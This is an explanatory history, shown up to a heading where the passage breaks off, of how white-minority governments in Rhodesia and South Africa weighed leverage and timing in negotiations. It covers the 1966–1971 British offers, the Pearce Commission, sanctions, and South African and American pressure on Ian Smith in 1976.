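# Bargaining leverage and timing in white-minority decisions to negotiate in Rhodesia and South Africa

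## White minority rule and what there was to bargain over

White minorities governed Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe) and neighbouring South Africa long after most of Africa had passed to majority rule, meaning government chosen by all adults with equal votes. In both countries, most adults were black. White rule lasted until 1979 in Rhodesia and until 1994 in South Africa. Both minorities gave it up through negotiation while they still had armies, after turning down earlier chances to settle. Historians still argue over whether the whites would have got better terms by negotiating sooner, when they were stronger.

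### Who governed

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company established the first white settlement in Rhodesia in 1890. The territory became a self-governing British colony in 1923, and for almost four decades Britain could veto its laws but never did, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Racial Discrimination and Repression in Southern Rhodesia* (1976). By 1964 two neighbouring British territories had become independent under black governments, as Zambia and Malawi. White Rhodesians wanted independence without majority rule, but Britain refused to grant it unless they guaranteed progress towards majority rule. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, and his party, the Rhodesian Front, issued a unilateral declaration of independence (UDI). Britain declared it a rebellion, the United Nations imposed sanctions, and no country recognised the new state.

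South Africa was already sovereign. The National Party, the party of Afrikaner nationalism, won the whites' election of 1948 and governed until 1994. Afrikaners, the Afrikaans-speaking descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, made up a little over half of the white electorate, and most other whites spoke English. The party's programme was apartheid, the separation of the races by law in politics, housing, schooling and work.

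Rhodesia's whites wanted recognised independence, which only Britain could grant, so Britain took part in every serious negotiation. South Africa was already legally independent, so its government had no colonial power to satisfy and could choose whom to talk to and when.

### The numbers

The Rhodesian population figures are official estimates from Hansard (1965), the record of the British Parliament, and the CIA's population report *Rhodesia* (1977). The South African totals come from *Nelson Mandela and the last Afrikaner leaders* (2015) by the historian Hermann Giliomee, who regards the fourfold growth of the black population as the most important social fact of the apartheid years. None of these figures include people of mixed or Asian descent.

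| Country and date | Black population | White population | Black people per white person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1965 | 4,020,000 | 219,000 | 18 | Hansard |
| Rhodesia, 1976 | 6,220,000 | 277,000 | 22 | CIA |
| South Africa, start of apartheid | just over 8 million | 2.5 million | 3 | Giliomee |
| South Africa, end of apartheid | over 31 million | 4.5 million | 7 | Giliomee |

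Many white Rhodesians were also recent immigrants who could leave again. The International Commission of Jurists estimated that 35 to 40 per cent of the whites living there in 1975 had arrived since UDI.

### The vote

Rhodesia's 1961 voting rules did not mention race but sorted voters onto two rolls by income, property and schooling. An annual income of £792 qualified a voter for the A roll, as did a smaller income combined with enough schooling; the B roll had lower thresholds. Since few Africans earned close to £792, the A roll just before UDI held 89,278 Europeans and 2,263 Africans. A-roll voters controlled 50 of the legislature's 65 seats and B-roll voters the other 15. Wengraf, in *Southern Rhodesia*, points out that this left Africans well short of a "blocking third", the share of seats they needed to stop whites from amending the constitution.

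In 1969 the Rhodesian Front replaced these rules with openly racial ones. Whites elected 50 members of the lower house. Africans had 16, eight of them chosen by tribal colleges of chiefs and other leaders. The African share could grow only as Africans paid a larger share of income tax, and only up to parity with whites. The tax Africans were paying in 1969 would have entitled them to no seats under this formula. The 1969 rules permanently ruled out majority rule, which the International Commission of Jurists judged the 1961 rules would have brought about some time in the twenty-first century.

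*The Rhodesian constitutional dispute* (2023) treats voting qualifications and seats as the crux of the quarrel, and describes the franchise as the whites' "final rampart against Africanisation". But the franchise could be widened while giving the new voters almost no power. Hansard records a British minister telling the Commons that, shortly before UDI, Smith was ready to put about a million African taxpayers on the B roll without a matching increase in African seats.

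In 1950 Hendrik Verwoerd, South Africa's minister for black affairs and later prime minister, ruled out direct black representation in Parliament, regardless of voters' qualifications, and offered self-government in the black townships instead. Black leaders refused. Verwoerd then confined black political rights to "homelands", rural reserves covering 13 per cent of the country, and linked even lifelong city dwellers to one of them. By the early 1980s, Giliomee writes, the government counted 8 million of some 22 million black South Africans as citizens of supposedly independent homelands, and so as foreigners with no claim to a South African vote.

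### The opposition

Two rival movements led the fight against white rule in Rhodesia. Joshua Nkomo founded the Zimbabwe African People's Union (ZAPU) in 1961. The Zimbabwe African National Union (ZANU) broke away from it in 1963 under Ndabaningi Sithole, whom Robert Mugabe later displaced. The government banned each within about a year of its founding and held their leaders from 1964 to 1974. Both movements turned to guerrilla war, and in 1976 Nkomo and Mugabe joined forces as the Patriotic Front. Their fighters depended on camps in the Frontline States, independent African neighbours that could press them to settle. From 1971, Bishop Abel Muzorewa led the African National Council, a legal, unarmed movement inside Rhodesia.

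The main South African movement was the African National Congress (ANC). The government banned it in 1960, after police shot dead about 70 black protesters at Sharpeville, and lifted the ban only in 1990. Nelson Mandela helped found its armed wing and was in prison from 1962. The ANC was closely allied with the South African Communist Party and received Soviet money and arms, so the government regarded it as an instrument of Moscow.

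### What each side stood to lose or gain

Land was one of the main issues in Rhodesia. The Land Tenure Act of 1969 set aside 45 million acres for whites and 45 million for a black population more than twenty times as large. The white half had nearly all the best soil and was close to the railways. Nationalists promised to redistribute the land, but the CIA expected a black government to move slowly because the economy depended on white commercial farms. This dependence gave white farmers leverage beyond military force and votes, since they could help a new government by staying or harm it by leaving.

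Work was divided just as sharply. In 1974 the average African employee in the white areas earned 401 Rhodesian dollars a year, while the average European earned 4,480. The statistics counted Asians and people of mixed descent as Europeans. The gap came partly from schooling, which the government also controlled, and partly from jobs that officials reserved for whites at white rates of pay. These included semi-skilled jobs that differed little from work Africans did for much less. A government answerable to black voters would be unlikely to keep this system.

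Whites also wanted to keep command of the army and police. By 1977, according to the CIA, black soldiers outnumbered white soldiers two to one, and black police outnumbered white police four to one. Control of these forces would depend on who appointed their officers.

White Rhodesians also opposed majority rule out of fear. Michel (2016), in *The White House and White Africa*, describes how one-party dictatorships and ethnic killing in newly independent African states hardened their opposition. He is equally clear that they were defending privilege, and quotes Smith's private remark that the white man had built Rhodesia "and intends to keep it". The two motives call for different concessions, because a guarantee of safety may satisfy a frightened minority but not people who want to keep ruling.

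South Africa's whites had similar stakes, including property, since the ANC called for nationalisation. When a 1988 poll around Johannesburg offered a list of five constitutions, 3 per cent of Afrikaners and 11 per cent of English-speakers picked a single parliament under majority control. The National Party came to want power-sharing, meaning rules that give a minority a guaranteed part in government or a veto over its decisions. The ANC wanted majority rule in one undivided state. In a 1989 letter from prison, Mandela wrote that blacks demanded majority rule, that whites wanted structural guarantees that it would not mean domination by blacks, and that the crucial task was to reconcile the two positions.

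### Leverage and the no-deal payoff

A party's no-deal payoff is what it can expect if talks fail, and this sets the least it will accept. Suppose a dealer has promised a woman $4,000 for her used car. Her no-deal payoff is $4,000, so she will turn down anything less from anyone else. Her neighbour wants the car and would have to pay $6,000 for the same model at a showroom, so any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal. Each has leverage over the other, meaning the ability to make the other side worse off by refusing a deal, or better off by agreeing to one. If the dealer then cuts his offer by $500 a month, the least the woman will accept falls with it, even though the car runs as well as before. A neighbour who knows about the dealer's cuts can wait for a lower price.

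For Smith's government, the no-deal payoff was to keep governing under sanctions and fight whatever war came, while for the guerrillas it was to keep fighting from foreign territory. Outsiders could raise or lower either payoff without signing anything. If both fell far enough, the result was what conflict scholars call a mutually hurting stalemate, which neither side can win and which harms both more than they will bear. Unlike the seller in the car example, who knows what the dealer will pay, nobody in Salisbury, the Rhodesian capital, or in Pretoria could say how long white rule would last without a deal.

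### Why white power was a wasting asset

In 1959 the British historian Arnold Toynbee, then among the most cited in the world, told South Africa's whites that their position would get worse. His article appeared in *Optima*, a journal of the mining company Anglo American. As Giliomee sets out the argument, the Spanish and Portuguese in Latin America had also exploited the native peoples, but the barriers to advancement there were not racial, so able people could cross them, and the settlers' descendants remained dominant even after independence. The Dutch and British in Africa had based their barriers on race, so a gifted black person in South Africa had no easy way into the ruling group.

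Such a minority could hold out for a time on its lead in technology and culture. But Toynbee thought that one people's culture spreads easily to another, so a lead of this kind was "a wasting asset". As the majority learned what the minority knew, its greater numbers would become decisive. The whites could accept life as "an unprivileged minority" under people they looked down on, which he admitted was very hard for human pride, or they could hold on by force against a rising revolt, which he thought would be fatal.

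In Rhodesia, the small number of whites became a military weakness. Ngwenyama's *A Study of Settler Resistance to African Nationalism*, written in the mid-1970s, traces the government's search for white soldiers. The government doubled national service from four and a half months to nine in 1966, and raised it to twelve a few years later. By 1973–74 it was calling up army reservists two or three times a year for about a month at a time, and giving police reservists in their forties six days' training on unfamiliar weapons. All these men had to leave jobs or farms to serve. Meanwhile the black population was growing by 3.6 per cent a year, enough to double every two decades, and in the first ten months of 1976 the country lost over 5,000 more whites than it gained.

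Brownell (2008), in *Rhodesia's War of Numbers*, argues that defeat in this demographic contest was directly responsible for the fall of the settler state, and that the guerrilla war added to existing strains. That probably claims too much, because whites left faster as the fighting spread, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

In South Africa the pressure came more through the economy than through conscription. *Listening to the silent majority* (Oltmans, 1990) reprints *The Economist*'s judgement that the white state was "doomed by demography and economics", whatever its military power. White-owned businesses needed black people as staff and as customers. Whites still held nearly all the top jobs in industry, but a third of middle managers were not white, and black consumers had more than half the country's spending power.

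Toynbee did not say, however, when his warning would come true. In the decade after he gave it, South Africa's economy grew by 5.9 per cent a year, and from the mid-1960s the government built what many regarded as the most formidable defence force in Africa. Whites were a shrinking share of the population, but for the time being they were better able to suppress the majority. South African officials who looked only ten years ahead had good reason to ignore him.

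A chance to act on the warning came almost at once. In 1960 Mandela, then on trial for treason, proposed that black voters elect sixty members of Parliament, slightly under a third of the total, with a review every five years. Giliomee considers this exactly the sort of measure Toynbee had in mind. He explains that the National Party would not accept it because sixty black members allied with the English-speaking opposition would almost certainly have finished the Afrikaners as a political force. The concession might have served whites as a whole, but it would have ruined the party that had to make it. The five-yearly review also raised the commitment problem, which is that a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

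### The seven decisions

- 1966–1972, Rhodesia: Smith rejects British terms in 1966 and 1968, then accepts an offer in 1971 that Britain drops in 1972.
- 24 September 1976, Rhodesia: Smith announces that he accepts majority rule within two years.
- 21 December 1979, Rhodesia: the Salisbury government and the Patriotic Front sign a settlement at Lancaster House in London.
- 15 August 1985, South Africa: President P. W. Botha refuses to release Mandela unconditionally.
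- 22 December 1988, Angola and Namibia: South Africa agrees to Namibian independence as Cuba agrees to leave Angola.
- 2 February 1990, South Africa: President F. W. de Klerk lifts the ban on the ANC and announces that he will free Mandela.
- September 1992 to November 1993, South Africa: de Klerk's government accepts a constitution-making body elected by all adults, then an interim constitution.

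## Rhodesia, 1966 to 1972: British offers and the limits of sanctions

Smith's government was at its strongest in the six years after UDI. Guerrilla attacks were few and small, and friendly white governments in South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique controlled its routes to the sea. Britain had ruled out force but could offer legal independence and an end to sanctions. It did so three times between 1966 and 1971, on terms that became more favorable to white Rhodesians.

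British ministers judged each offer by principles that dated from Alec Douglas-Home's Conservative government of 1963–64. The principles set no date for majority rule, but they required unimpeded progress towards it and guarantees against constitutional amendments that would reverse that progress. They also required an immediate improvement in Africans' political status and a start to ending racial discrimination. The fifth required that the settlement be acceptable to the people of Rhodesia as a whole. Harold Wilson's Labour government added a sixth, that neither the majority nor the minority should oppress the other.

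### HMS Tiger, 1966

Wilson and Smith met on the cruiser HMS *Tiger* off Gibraltar from 2 to 4 December 1966. Wilson was working to a deadline. He had promised other Commonwealth leaders that, if Smith would not end the rebellion, Britain would withdraw its earlier offers, refuse independence before majority rule and ask the UN for mandatory sanctions before the end of the year.

*Rhodesia Rides a Tiger* (Cockram, 1966) reprints the draft the two men produced. The lower house would have 33 A-roll seats, 17 B-roll seats and 17 seats reserved for Europeans. Almost all Africans over 30 could join the B roll. Whites would therefore start with control of 50 of the 67 seats, compared with 50 of 65 before UDI. As more Africans qualified for the A roll, a commission would redraw the constituencies so that their share of A-roll seats rose in proportion. Black members would have a majority once they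 held the 17 B-roll seats and 17 of the A-roll seats, so about half the A roll had to be African, up from about 2.5 per cent just before UDI.

The draft also gave each race a veto over changes to the most important clauses of the constitution. A new Senate would have 12 Europeans, eight elected Africans and six chiefs. Changing those clauses would take three-quarters of both houses voting together, or 70 of 93 votes, so any 24 members could block a change. There would be 25 B-roll members and elected African senators, and 29 European senators and holders of European reserved seats. Whites would have kept their veto after majority rule.

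The same document set out how the rebellion would end. Rhodesia's parliament would dissolve, and the British governor, Sir Humphrey Gibbs, would appoint Smith to lead a broader interim government that included Africans. Gibbs would be commander-in-chief, advised by a council with one British member. A Royal Commission would then test opinion, and Britain would grant independence only if Rhodesians approved.

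Smith's cabinet rejected the document on 5 December. In the press report *Mr Smith Explains Rejection Of H.M.S. Tiger Document* (Papers Past, New Zealand), Smith blamed the surrender of power to an "unrepresentative interim government". *Rhodesia after the tiger* (1967) similarly argues that the two governments could have settled the constitution and the return to legality if they had kept the two questions separate and trusted each other.

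It is doubtful whether Smith had really accepted the constitution. In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard, Douglas-Home said that Smith had accepted it, and Wilson replied that Smith had reserved his position on the whole document and had since gone back on the constitutional part. Smith's next move supports Wilson's account. According to Hansard for December 1967, he proposed that chiefs should fill all the African seats in the Senate, which would have cut the elected African vote from 25 to 17 at most, seven short of a veto.

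Even so, Smith had good reason to refuse, because he would have had to hand over power first and receive independence later, if at all. If the Royal Commission had then found that Africans opposed the terms, he would have given up UDI for nothing, with a British-appointed governor in command of his army.

### HMS Fearless, 1968

Wilson did ask the UN for mandatory sanctions, but his refusal to grant independence before majority rule lasted less than two years. In October 1968 he met Smith again, on HMS *Fearless* at Gibraltar, and renewed the offer of independence before majority rule.

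The new proposals, which Wilson described to the Commons on 15 October 1968 (Hansard), kept the main features of the *Tiger* constitution. Up to a million Africans would get B-roll votes. Britain no longer insisted on a particular make-up of the legislature, provided directly elected Africans always had a blocking quarter. It would accept an easier return to legality, and it offered up to £50 million over ten years for African education if Rhodesia matched it. Better schooling would in time put more Africans on the A roll.

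Wilson insisted on an outside guarantee. He wanted Rhodesians to be able, for a limited number of years, to challenge constitutional amendments before the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court in London. He told the Commons that guarantees had been by far the hardest subject in 30 hours of talks. Once Britain had granted independence and lifted sanctions, it would have had no other way to hold Smith to the bargain, and Smith had already overthrown one constitution. Smith took the proposals home without accepting them, and his party brought in the openly racial constitution of 1969 instead.

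### The agreement of November 1971

The Conservatives returned to office in 1970. Douglas-Home, now foreign secretary, signed an agreement with Smith on 24 November 1971, which Hansard prints in full. The agreement started from the 1969 constitution, under which the House of Assembly had 50 white and 16 African members.

Africans who passed the same income and schooling tests as whites would join a new "higher roll". Each time this roll grew by another 6 per cent of the size of the white roll, Africans would gain two seats. If there were 100,000 white voters, for example, every 6,000 Africans added to the higher roll would bring two seats. After 17 such steps the two rolls would be about the same size, and Africans and whites would have 50 seats each. Voters on both rolls would then elect ten more members together, and a black majority could come only through those ten seats.

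Whites would keep their 50 seats permanently. Denis Healey, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, pointed out that 37 white members could block any constitutional change in a house of 110 (Hansard, 1 December 1971). Until the last ten seats were due, African members could also block amendments, which needed a majority of the African members and a majority of the white members. But rural electoral colleges of chiefs, headmen and councillors would choose 24 of the 50 African members at parity, according to a contemporary report in Papers Past. African voters could then decide by referendum whether to replace those 24 with directly elected members.

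Under the agreement, Smith would stay in power throughout. It did not require an interim government or allow appeals to London, the two demands he had resisted in 1966 and 1968. Douglas-Home told the Commons on 25 November that "there can be no effective external guarantee if force is ruled out" (Hansard). A commission would review the racial laws, including the Land Tenure Act, but Smith could reject its advice for reasons that "any Government" would find overriding. In return for changing his constitution, he would get legal independence, an end to British sanctions and up to £50 million in development aid.

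The threshold for a black majority was much the same as in the HMS *Tiger* proposals, which required roughly as many Africans as whites to have the higher qualification. But the qualification itself had risen, and Healey said the lowest income that would qualify a voter was now twice the figure in the 1961 constitution.

### Estimates of when majority rule would come

Douglas-Home declined to give a date for majority rule, saying that too much depended on economic growth and on how many Africans registered. Others made estimates, the most detailed by Claire Palley, a professor at Queen's University and an authority on the Rhodesian constitution. *Majority rule in 2035* (1971), another press report in Papers Past, summarises her *Sunday Times* analysis. *‘Normal Political Activities’* (White, 2012), a history of how Africans came to reject the agreement, cites her figures for the 1961 constitution.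 The other estimates come from the Commons debate of 1 December.

| Terms | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 constitution | Sir Edgar Whitehead, former prime minister | African rule by 1976 |
| 1961 constitution | Palley | Majority rule in 2015 at the earliest, more probably 2023 |
| *Fearless*, 1968 | Rhodesia's chief justice, as quoted by Wilson | Majority rule in as little as 7 years |
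| *Fearless*, 1968 | Wilson | Majority rule in about 15 years |
| *Fearless*, 1968 | Palley | No majority rule before 1999 |
| 1971 agreement | Healey | Equal numbers of seats in 2014 at the earliest |
| 1971 agreement | Palley | Equal numbers of seats in 2026, majority rule in 2035 at the earliest |

The estimates vary widely because the date of majority rule depended on how fast African schooling and incomes would grow. Palley's date of 2035 was a best case. She assumed that Smith and his successors would act in good faith, that secondary schools would expand greatly and that every qualified African would register, and she left out the income test. She found that if schooling grew more slowly, majority rule would still be many years away in 2071.

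Smith's government could also influence both sides of the ratio. It ran most of the schools, and Palley (1972), in *Rhodesia: The Time-Scale for Majority Rule*, cites Smith's statement that it was not Rhodesia's policy to educate people so that they could vote. It could recruit white immigrants, and about 12,000 arrived in 1970. Each new white voter raised the number of Africans needed for the next pair of seats. Smith told the Rhodesian parliament that, with the economy and immigration growing, no European need feel anxious about his future in Rhodesia.

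By Palley's figures, the terms Smith signed in 1971 would have brought majority rule at least 36 years later than the terms he refused in 1968. Her individual dates are too uncertain to rely on much, but the 1971 terms clearly meant a longer wait. Holding out had so far won the whites a better offer. A change of government in London helped them, as did the 1969 constitution, which made even slow progress look like a concession.

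### The Pearce Commission

The agreement still had to satisfy the fifth principle, so Britain appointed Lord Pearce, a retired senior judge, to find out whether the people of Rhodesia as a whole would accept it. His commission arrived on 11 January 1972 and worked until March. Twenty-one commissioners travelled through the country's seven provinces, explained the terms in a simplified version and on the radio, and heard opinions at public meetings and in private, but did not hold a vote. Shamuyarira, in *Rhodesia after the Pearce Commission Report, 1972*, says 6 per cent of the population gave evidence. He belonged to a nationalist movement and calls the agreement a sell-out, but he quotes the commission's report at length.

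Pearce concluded that most whites accepted the terms and most Africans rejected them, so the people as a whole did not find them acceptable. In two provinces the commissioners could not reach a firm conclusion about African opinion. The chiefs' answers most surprised the Rhodesian government, which paid the chiefs and relied on them to speak for rural Africans. Their national council had unanimously accepted the agreement in Salisbury. But of the 184 chiefs the commissioners saw, many of them among their own people, 44 accepted it, 87 rejected it and 53 gave no opinion.

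Smith's government said that agitators had frightened Africans into saying no. Douglas-Home told the Commons on 23 May 1972 that Pearce had found very extensive intimidation by African organisations (Hansard). The passages Shamuyarira quotes are milder and describe "sporadic outbreaks" of pressure on a minority. In both accounts, Pearce did not think the intimidation had changed the result. The commissioners thought it improbable that a few people could intimidate the majority within weeks in a country with such tight security. When they checked with people who were clearly not under pressure, they nearly always heard the same answer.

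Africans raised many objections to the agreement. Their leaders said that nobody had consulted them, that the agreement started from the 1969 constitution, and that settlers who had discarded two constitutions in five years would not keep their promises. Douglas-Home acknowledged that a great many Africans saw no guarantee that Smith would carry out the terms. The lack of an outside guarantee made the agreement harder for Africans to accept, although it had made it easier for Smith to sign.

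The "no" campaign was also well organised. The agreement required Smith to allow normal political activity during the test, and Bishop Muzorewa's African National Council, founded in December 1971, used this freedom to campaign. White shows that the banned parties, ZAPU and ZANU, had created the Council, although many observers at the time thought it was a new and spontaneous movement. Men whom Smith had kept out of the negotiations, some of them still in detention, therefore helped to defeat the agreement.

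The deal failed because Britain had given a veto to Africans, who had taken no part in the negotiations. Neither government had expected them to use it so decisively. White quotes Lord Goodman, one of the British negotiators, as saying that Smith had assured him the chiefs could deliver the African vote. British ministers had also warned Africans that they would get no better terms and no further help if they refused. But the deal offered a black majority in 2035 at the earliest, so they had little to lose by waiting. James Callaghan, for the Labour opposition, concluded that Africans should be brought into the next talks at the beginning "rather than allowed to exercise a veto at the end".

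After the report, the Rhodesian government withdrew from the agreement, according to The National Archives. Britain kept sanctions in place and, according to Windrich's *Resolving the Rhodesian Conflict*, decided to stand aside until Rhodesians showed that they could agree among themselves.

### What sanctions did to the economy

Britain first imposed its own embargoes in 1965, including one on oil, and stationed warships off the Mozambican port of Beira to stop tankers. In December 1966 the UN Security Council banned imports of Rhodesia's main products, including tobacco, chrome, sugar and meat, and banned sales of oil, arms and vehicles to Rhodesia. In May 1968 the Council extended the ban to nearly all trade and investment, with exceptions for medical and some humanitarian supplies. Michel notes that Rhodesia was the first country to come under comprehensive mandatory UN sanctions.

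South Africa refused to take part in sanctions from the start. Its prime minister, John Vorster, said in November 1966 that his country did not join boycotts and would not let others force it to. Rhodesian goods could therefore be resold through South Africa. Samasuwo (2002) traces how Rhodesian beef reached South Africa and overseas markets under a 1964 trade agreement and earned enough foreign currency for farmers to begin moving into other products. Mozambique's ports offered another route. Cockram reports that the American company Union Carbide had stockpiled 140,000 tons of chrome ore there and kept drawing on it. Black-ruled Zambia, which depended on Rhodesia for transport, also kept buying Rhodesian goods. In 1971 the US Congress openly permitted imports of Rhodesian chrome.

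Sanctions hurt at first. Tobacco farmers, the largest exporters, received £24.5 million in 1966, down from £34 million the year before. But *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions*, which Hawkins wrote after eight months of mandatory measures, already reported signs of renewed growth. Output rose strongly until 1974, partly because local factories began making goods the country had previously imported. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) compare the blockade to a war or a depression, which also loosens an economy's ties to the world's main commercial centres. After 1974 growth stalled, and output fell in 1977 and 1978 as the war spread.

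The Conservative MP Sir Robin Turton told the Commons that by 1971 the value of Rhodesia's exports was within 3 per cent of its level before sanctions. But the population had grown by more than a fifth in the meantime, so exports per person were down by roughly a fifth even before allowing for inflation. Sellers also had to give discounts and pay middlemen, which left the country short of foreign currency for machinery and spare parts. Samasuwo concludes that the crisis that sanctions helped to create eventually wiped out the beef industry's gains. The historian Alois Mlambo gives sanctions a significant part in the final settlement, alongside the guerrilla war and diplomatic pressure.

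### Why sanctions did not force a settlement

Sanctions mostly hurt Africans, who could not vote Smith out. Douglas-Home said after his visit to Salisbury that only a few Europeans had suffered, while 40,000 African boys were entering the labour market each year with too few jobs for them. Palley's figures show that African employment grew by 24 per cent between 1961 and 1971, while the African population grew by 40 per cent. The gap had several causes, but sanctions made it harder to close.

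Sanctions gave Britain some leverage. Labour MPs argued that the threat of mandatory sanctions had brought Smith to the talks on HMS *Tiger*, and Healey said in 1971 that Smith had admitted their effect. Smith plainly wanted them lifted. But sanctions made refusing a deal only slightly worse for him, and each offer before 1971 would have required him to risk control of the country in exchange for relief from a burden that most whites could bear. He signed in 1971, when Britain asked for much less.

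To make sanctions hurt Rhodesia more, Britain would have had to close the trade routes through South Africa and Mozambique. British ministers feared that a quarrel with South Africa would damage Britain's already weak economy. A South African minister publicly reminded them in 1966 that British investors had R1,900 million in his country. The journalist Colin Legum called the resulting sanctions "a blockade with a built-in sieve". South Africa could have closed the largest gap in the sanctions itself, because so much of Rhodesia's trade crossed its territory, but it did not use that power against Smith until the mid-1970s.

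## Rhodesia, 1974 to 1976: South Africa presses Smith to accept majority rule

In April 1974 army officers in Lisbon overthrew the Portuguese government, which had been fighting guerrillas in its African colonies for over a decade. Mozambique became independent in June 1975 under Frelimo, the Marxist movement that had fought the Portuguese there. President Samora Machel gave Zimbabwean guerrillas bases near Rhodesia's eastern border. In March 1976 he closed that border, cutting Rhodesia's rail routes to the ports of Beira and Maputo. Rhodesia's only remaining rail routes to the sea ran through South Africa, one by way of Botswana and a newer one directly across the border at Beitbridge. Almost all of Rhodesia's fuel and arms also came through South Africa.

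John Vorster, the South African prime minister, now had leverage that Britain had never had, because he could stop the trains.

### Why Vorster wanted a settlement

Vorster had started to press for a settlement before the border closed. According to South African History Online, he began to campaign for peace in Rhodesia towards the end of 1974, with the backing of Zambia's president, Kenneth Kaunda. The campaign was part of his policy of détente, through which he hoped to normalise relations with black African governments. He told his party in September 1976 that he had seen from the beginning that South Africa's way back to the West lay through Africa (*Southern Africa Record Number Eight*, South African Institute of International Affairs, 1977). Kaunda had his own reasons to help, since he put the cost of sanctions to Zambia at more than $450 million over three years.

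South Africa could accept a black government in a neighbouring country. In June 1976 Vorster told Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that South Africa had a closer union with Botswana, Swaziland and Lesotho than the European Common Market had, according to the Wilson Center's transcript, *Conversation between Prime Minister of South Africa Balthazar Vorster and US Secretary* (1976). A black-ruled Rhodesia that still needed South African railways might have had a similar relationship with South Africa.

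A long war in Rhodesia was more dangerous to Vorster, because it might bring in the Cuban troops who had just helped a Marxist movement take power in Angola. In August 1976 Rhodesian troops raided a large guerrilla camp in Mozambique. Such raids helped Smith to hold on, but they also put South Africa at risk. That month South Africa's ambassador in Washington, R. F. "Pik" Botha (no relation of P. W. Botha), told Kissinger that attacks on Rhodesia's neighbours would draw South Africa into a "maelstrom" (Scarnecchia 2023, in *Liberation Struggles in Southern Africa*).

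### Persuasion, 1974 and 1975

Vorster began with mild pressure. In late 1974, at his urging, Smith let the detained nationalist leaders out to attend talks in Zambia. In 1975 Vorster gave notice that he would withdraw the South African police units that had helped patrol Rhodesia's northern border since 1967, and they left that year. Pik Botha later put their number at "a couple of thousand" and wanted Kissinger to mention the withdrawal to Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, as proof that South Africa was serious. The loss hurt Rhodesia, which was short of white manpower, but Smith could still fight without the police units.

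In late August 1975 Vorster and Kaunda brought Smith and the nationalists together in a South African railway carriage on the Victoria Falls bridge, halfway between Rhodesia and Zambia. The talks broke down almost at once. The nationalists wanted immunity for exiled leaders so that they could come to Rhodesia for detailed negotiations, and Smith refused. Vorster had got Smith to the table but had not yet made him face serious consequences for leaving. *History lesson* (Miller 2016), an extract from a book on Vorster's foreign policy, describes Vorster's efforts in these two years as only tentative nudging.

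Smith then negotiated with Joshua Nkomo alone, from December 1975 until March 1976. Vorster later told Kissinger that the dispute was "only a question" of how many years of schooling a voter should have. That probably understates the gap, because Smith and Nkomo also disagreed over how soon black voters should be in the majority. Smith let the talks fail even though South Africa, Britain and Zambia all thought Nkomo the most moderate of the nationalist leaders.

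On 20 March 1976, the day after the talks ended, Smith said he did not believe in majority rule, "not in a thousand years". Sebenius, Burns and colleagues (2016), in *Henry Kissinger*, set this remark beside the broadcast he made six months later. On 22 March James Callaghan, then Britain's foreign secretary and soon its prime minister, announced that Britain would negotiate only if Smith accepted majority rule, with elections within eighteen months to two years and no independence before then. The agreement Smith had signed in 1971 would have delayed majority rule for decades.

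### What Kissinger offered Vorster

Kissinger took up Rhodesia in April 1976, mainly because of Angola. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976) records him telling Pik Botha that the minority's oppression of the majority was not really the issue, and that unless the Cubans left Africa there would be a race war and the Soviets would get in. He thought earlier negotiators had failed because they began with Smith, who led a minority with no reason to give up its dominance. According to Sebenius and colleagues, his method was to work first on the governments that could change Smith's situation, and to meet Smith only when he was sure of success.

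Kissinger met Vorster in West Germany on 23 June, a week after police had fired on protesting schoolchildren in Soweto, the black township outside Johannesburg, and set off riots across the country. Vorster thought that 15,000 Rhodesian troops could fight a few thousand guerrillas for 15 years if the Cubans and Soviets stayed out. Kissinger compared Rhodesia to Algeria, where France had faced a guerrilla movement that grew as the war went on. By the end of the meeting, Vorster conceded that the Rhodesian position would collapse in "X years", but he would not specify two.

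Kissinger used this to argue for speed. He said the whites had perhaps a year to settle with men like Nkomo, after which they would have to deal with the guerrilla commanders. He added that the United States could support a government under Nkomo but could never support Smith. Vorster answered that if the deal was reasonable enough to sell to his own people, he could sell it to Smith or, failing that, to Smith's deputy, David Smith. He meant a deal that gave whites good reason to stay and some assurance of compensation if they left.

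Kissinger may also have threatened Vorster. Scarnecchia found in British records that Kissinger told Callaghan on 5 August he had warned Vorster that the United States would turn against South Africa if Vorster backed down. Kissinger suggested that Washington could discourage investment there. The transcript of the June dinner contains no such threat, but Kissinger and Vorster had talked alone for about two hours beforehand. Kissinger also had reason to exaggerate, since Callaghan had just asked him whether Vorster could deliver.

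The British wanted Vorster to go further. Kissinger met Anthony Crosland, Callaghan's successor as foreign secretary, in London on 4 September. British officials who had just toured the Frontline States reported at the meeting that the African presidents wanted Smith out first. Kissinger replied that he would then have to ask Vorster to overthrow Smith, and Crosland agreed. Kissinger added that in June he had told Vorster a settlement would buy South Africa time to deal with its own problems, but that he could no longer use this argument after the riots. The exchange is in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

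Vorster refused when they met in Zurich that evening. He said the Rhodesians could depose Smith, but South Africa could not be seen to do it. Many of his voters regarded white Rhodesians as kin, and the right wing of his party was watching for a betrayal. When the Americans asked him instead to guarantee that Smith would keep to an agreement, he called this "a horse of a different color". He had also expected the African presidents to commit themselves before he approached Smith, but he gave way when Kissinger asked him to secure Smith's agreement first.

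In return Vorster got several promises, which Miller traces through the South African cabinet minutes and American records:

- An international fund would protect white property. A white farmer who wanted to sell could sell to a public authority for a percentage of the farm's value before independence. The percentage would rise every year for five years, later ten, so that it paid to stay.
- As long as President Gerald Ford was in office, the United States would veto any UN decision under Chapter VII of the Charter, the chapter that allows mandatory sanctions.
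- Kissinger would visit South Africa and meet leaders of the black homelands, which would lend apartheid some respectability.
- If communist forces attacked a black government in Salisbury, Washington would find it easier to intervene than if they attacked Smith. Kissinger implied this without promising it, and Miller calls the assurance hollow.

Kissinger gave up little by making these promises. American officials spoke of $1.3 billion for the fund, but when Vorster asked whether the money was available, Kissinger admitted that it would not be until the next session of Congress. Vorster would not contribute himself, because people would see a contribution as selling out the Rhodesians. The promise of a veto would lapse if Ford lost the election on 2 November. Vorster's cabinet nevertheless thought the results "almost unbelievable". South Africa had been almost friendless since its failed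 intervention in Angola, and an American secretary of state was now asking for its help.

### Pretoria, 19 September 1976

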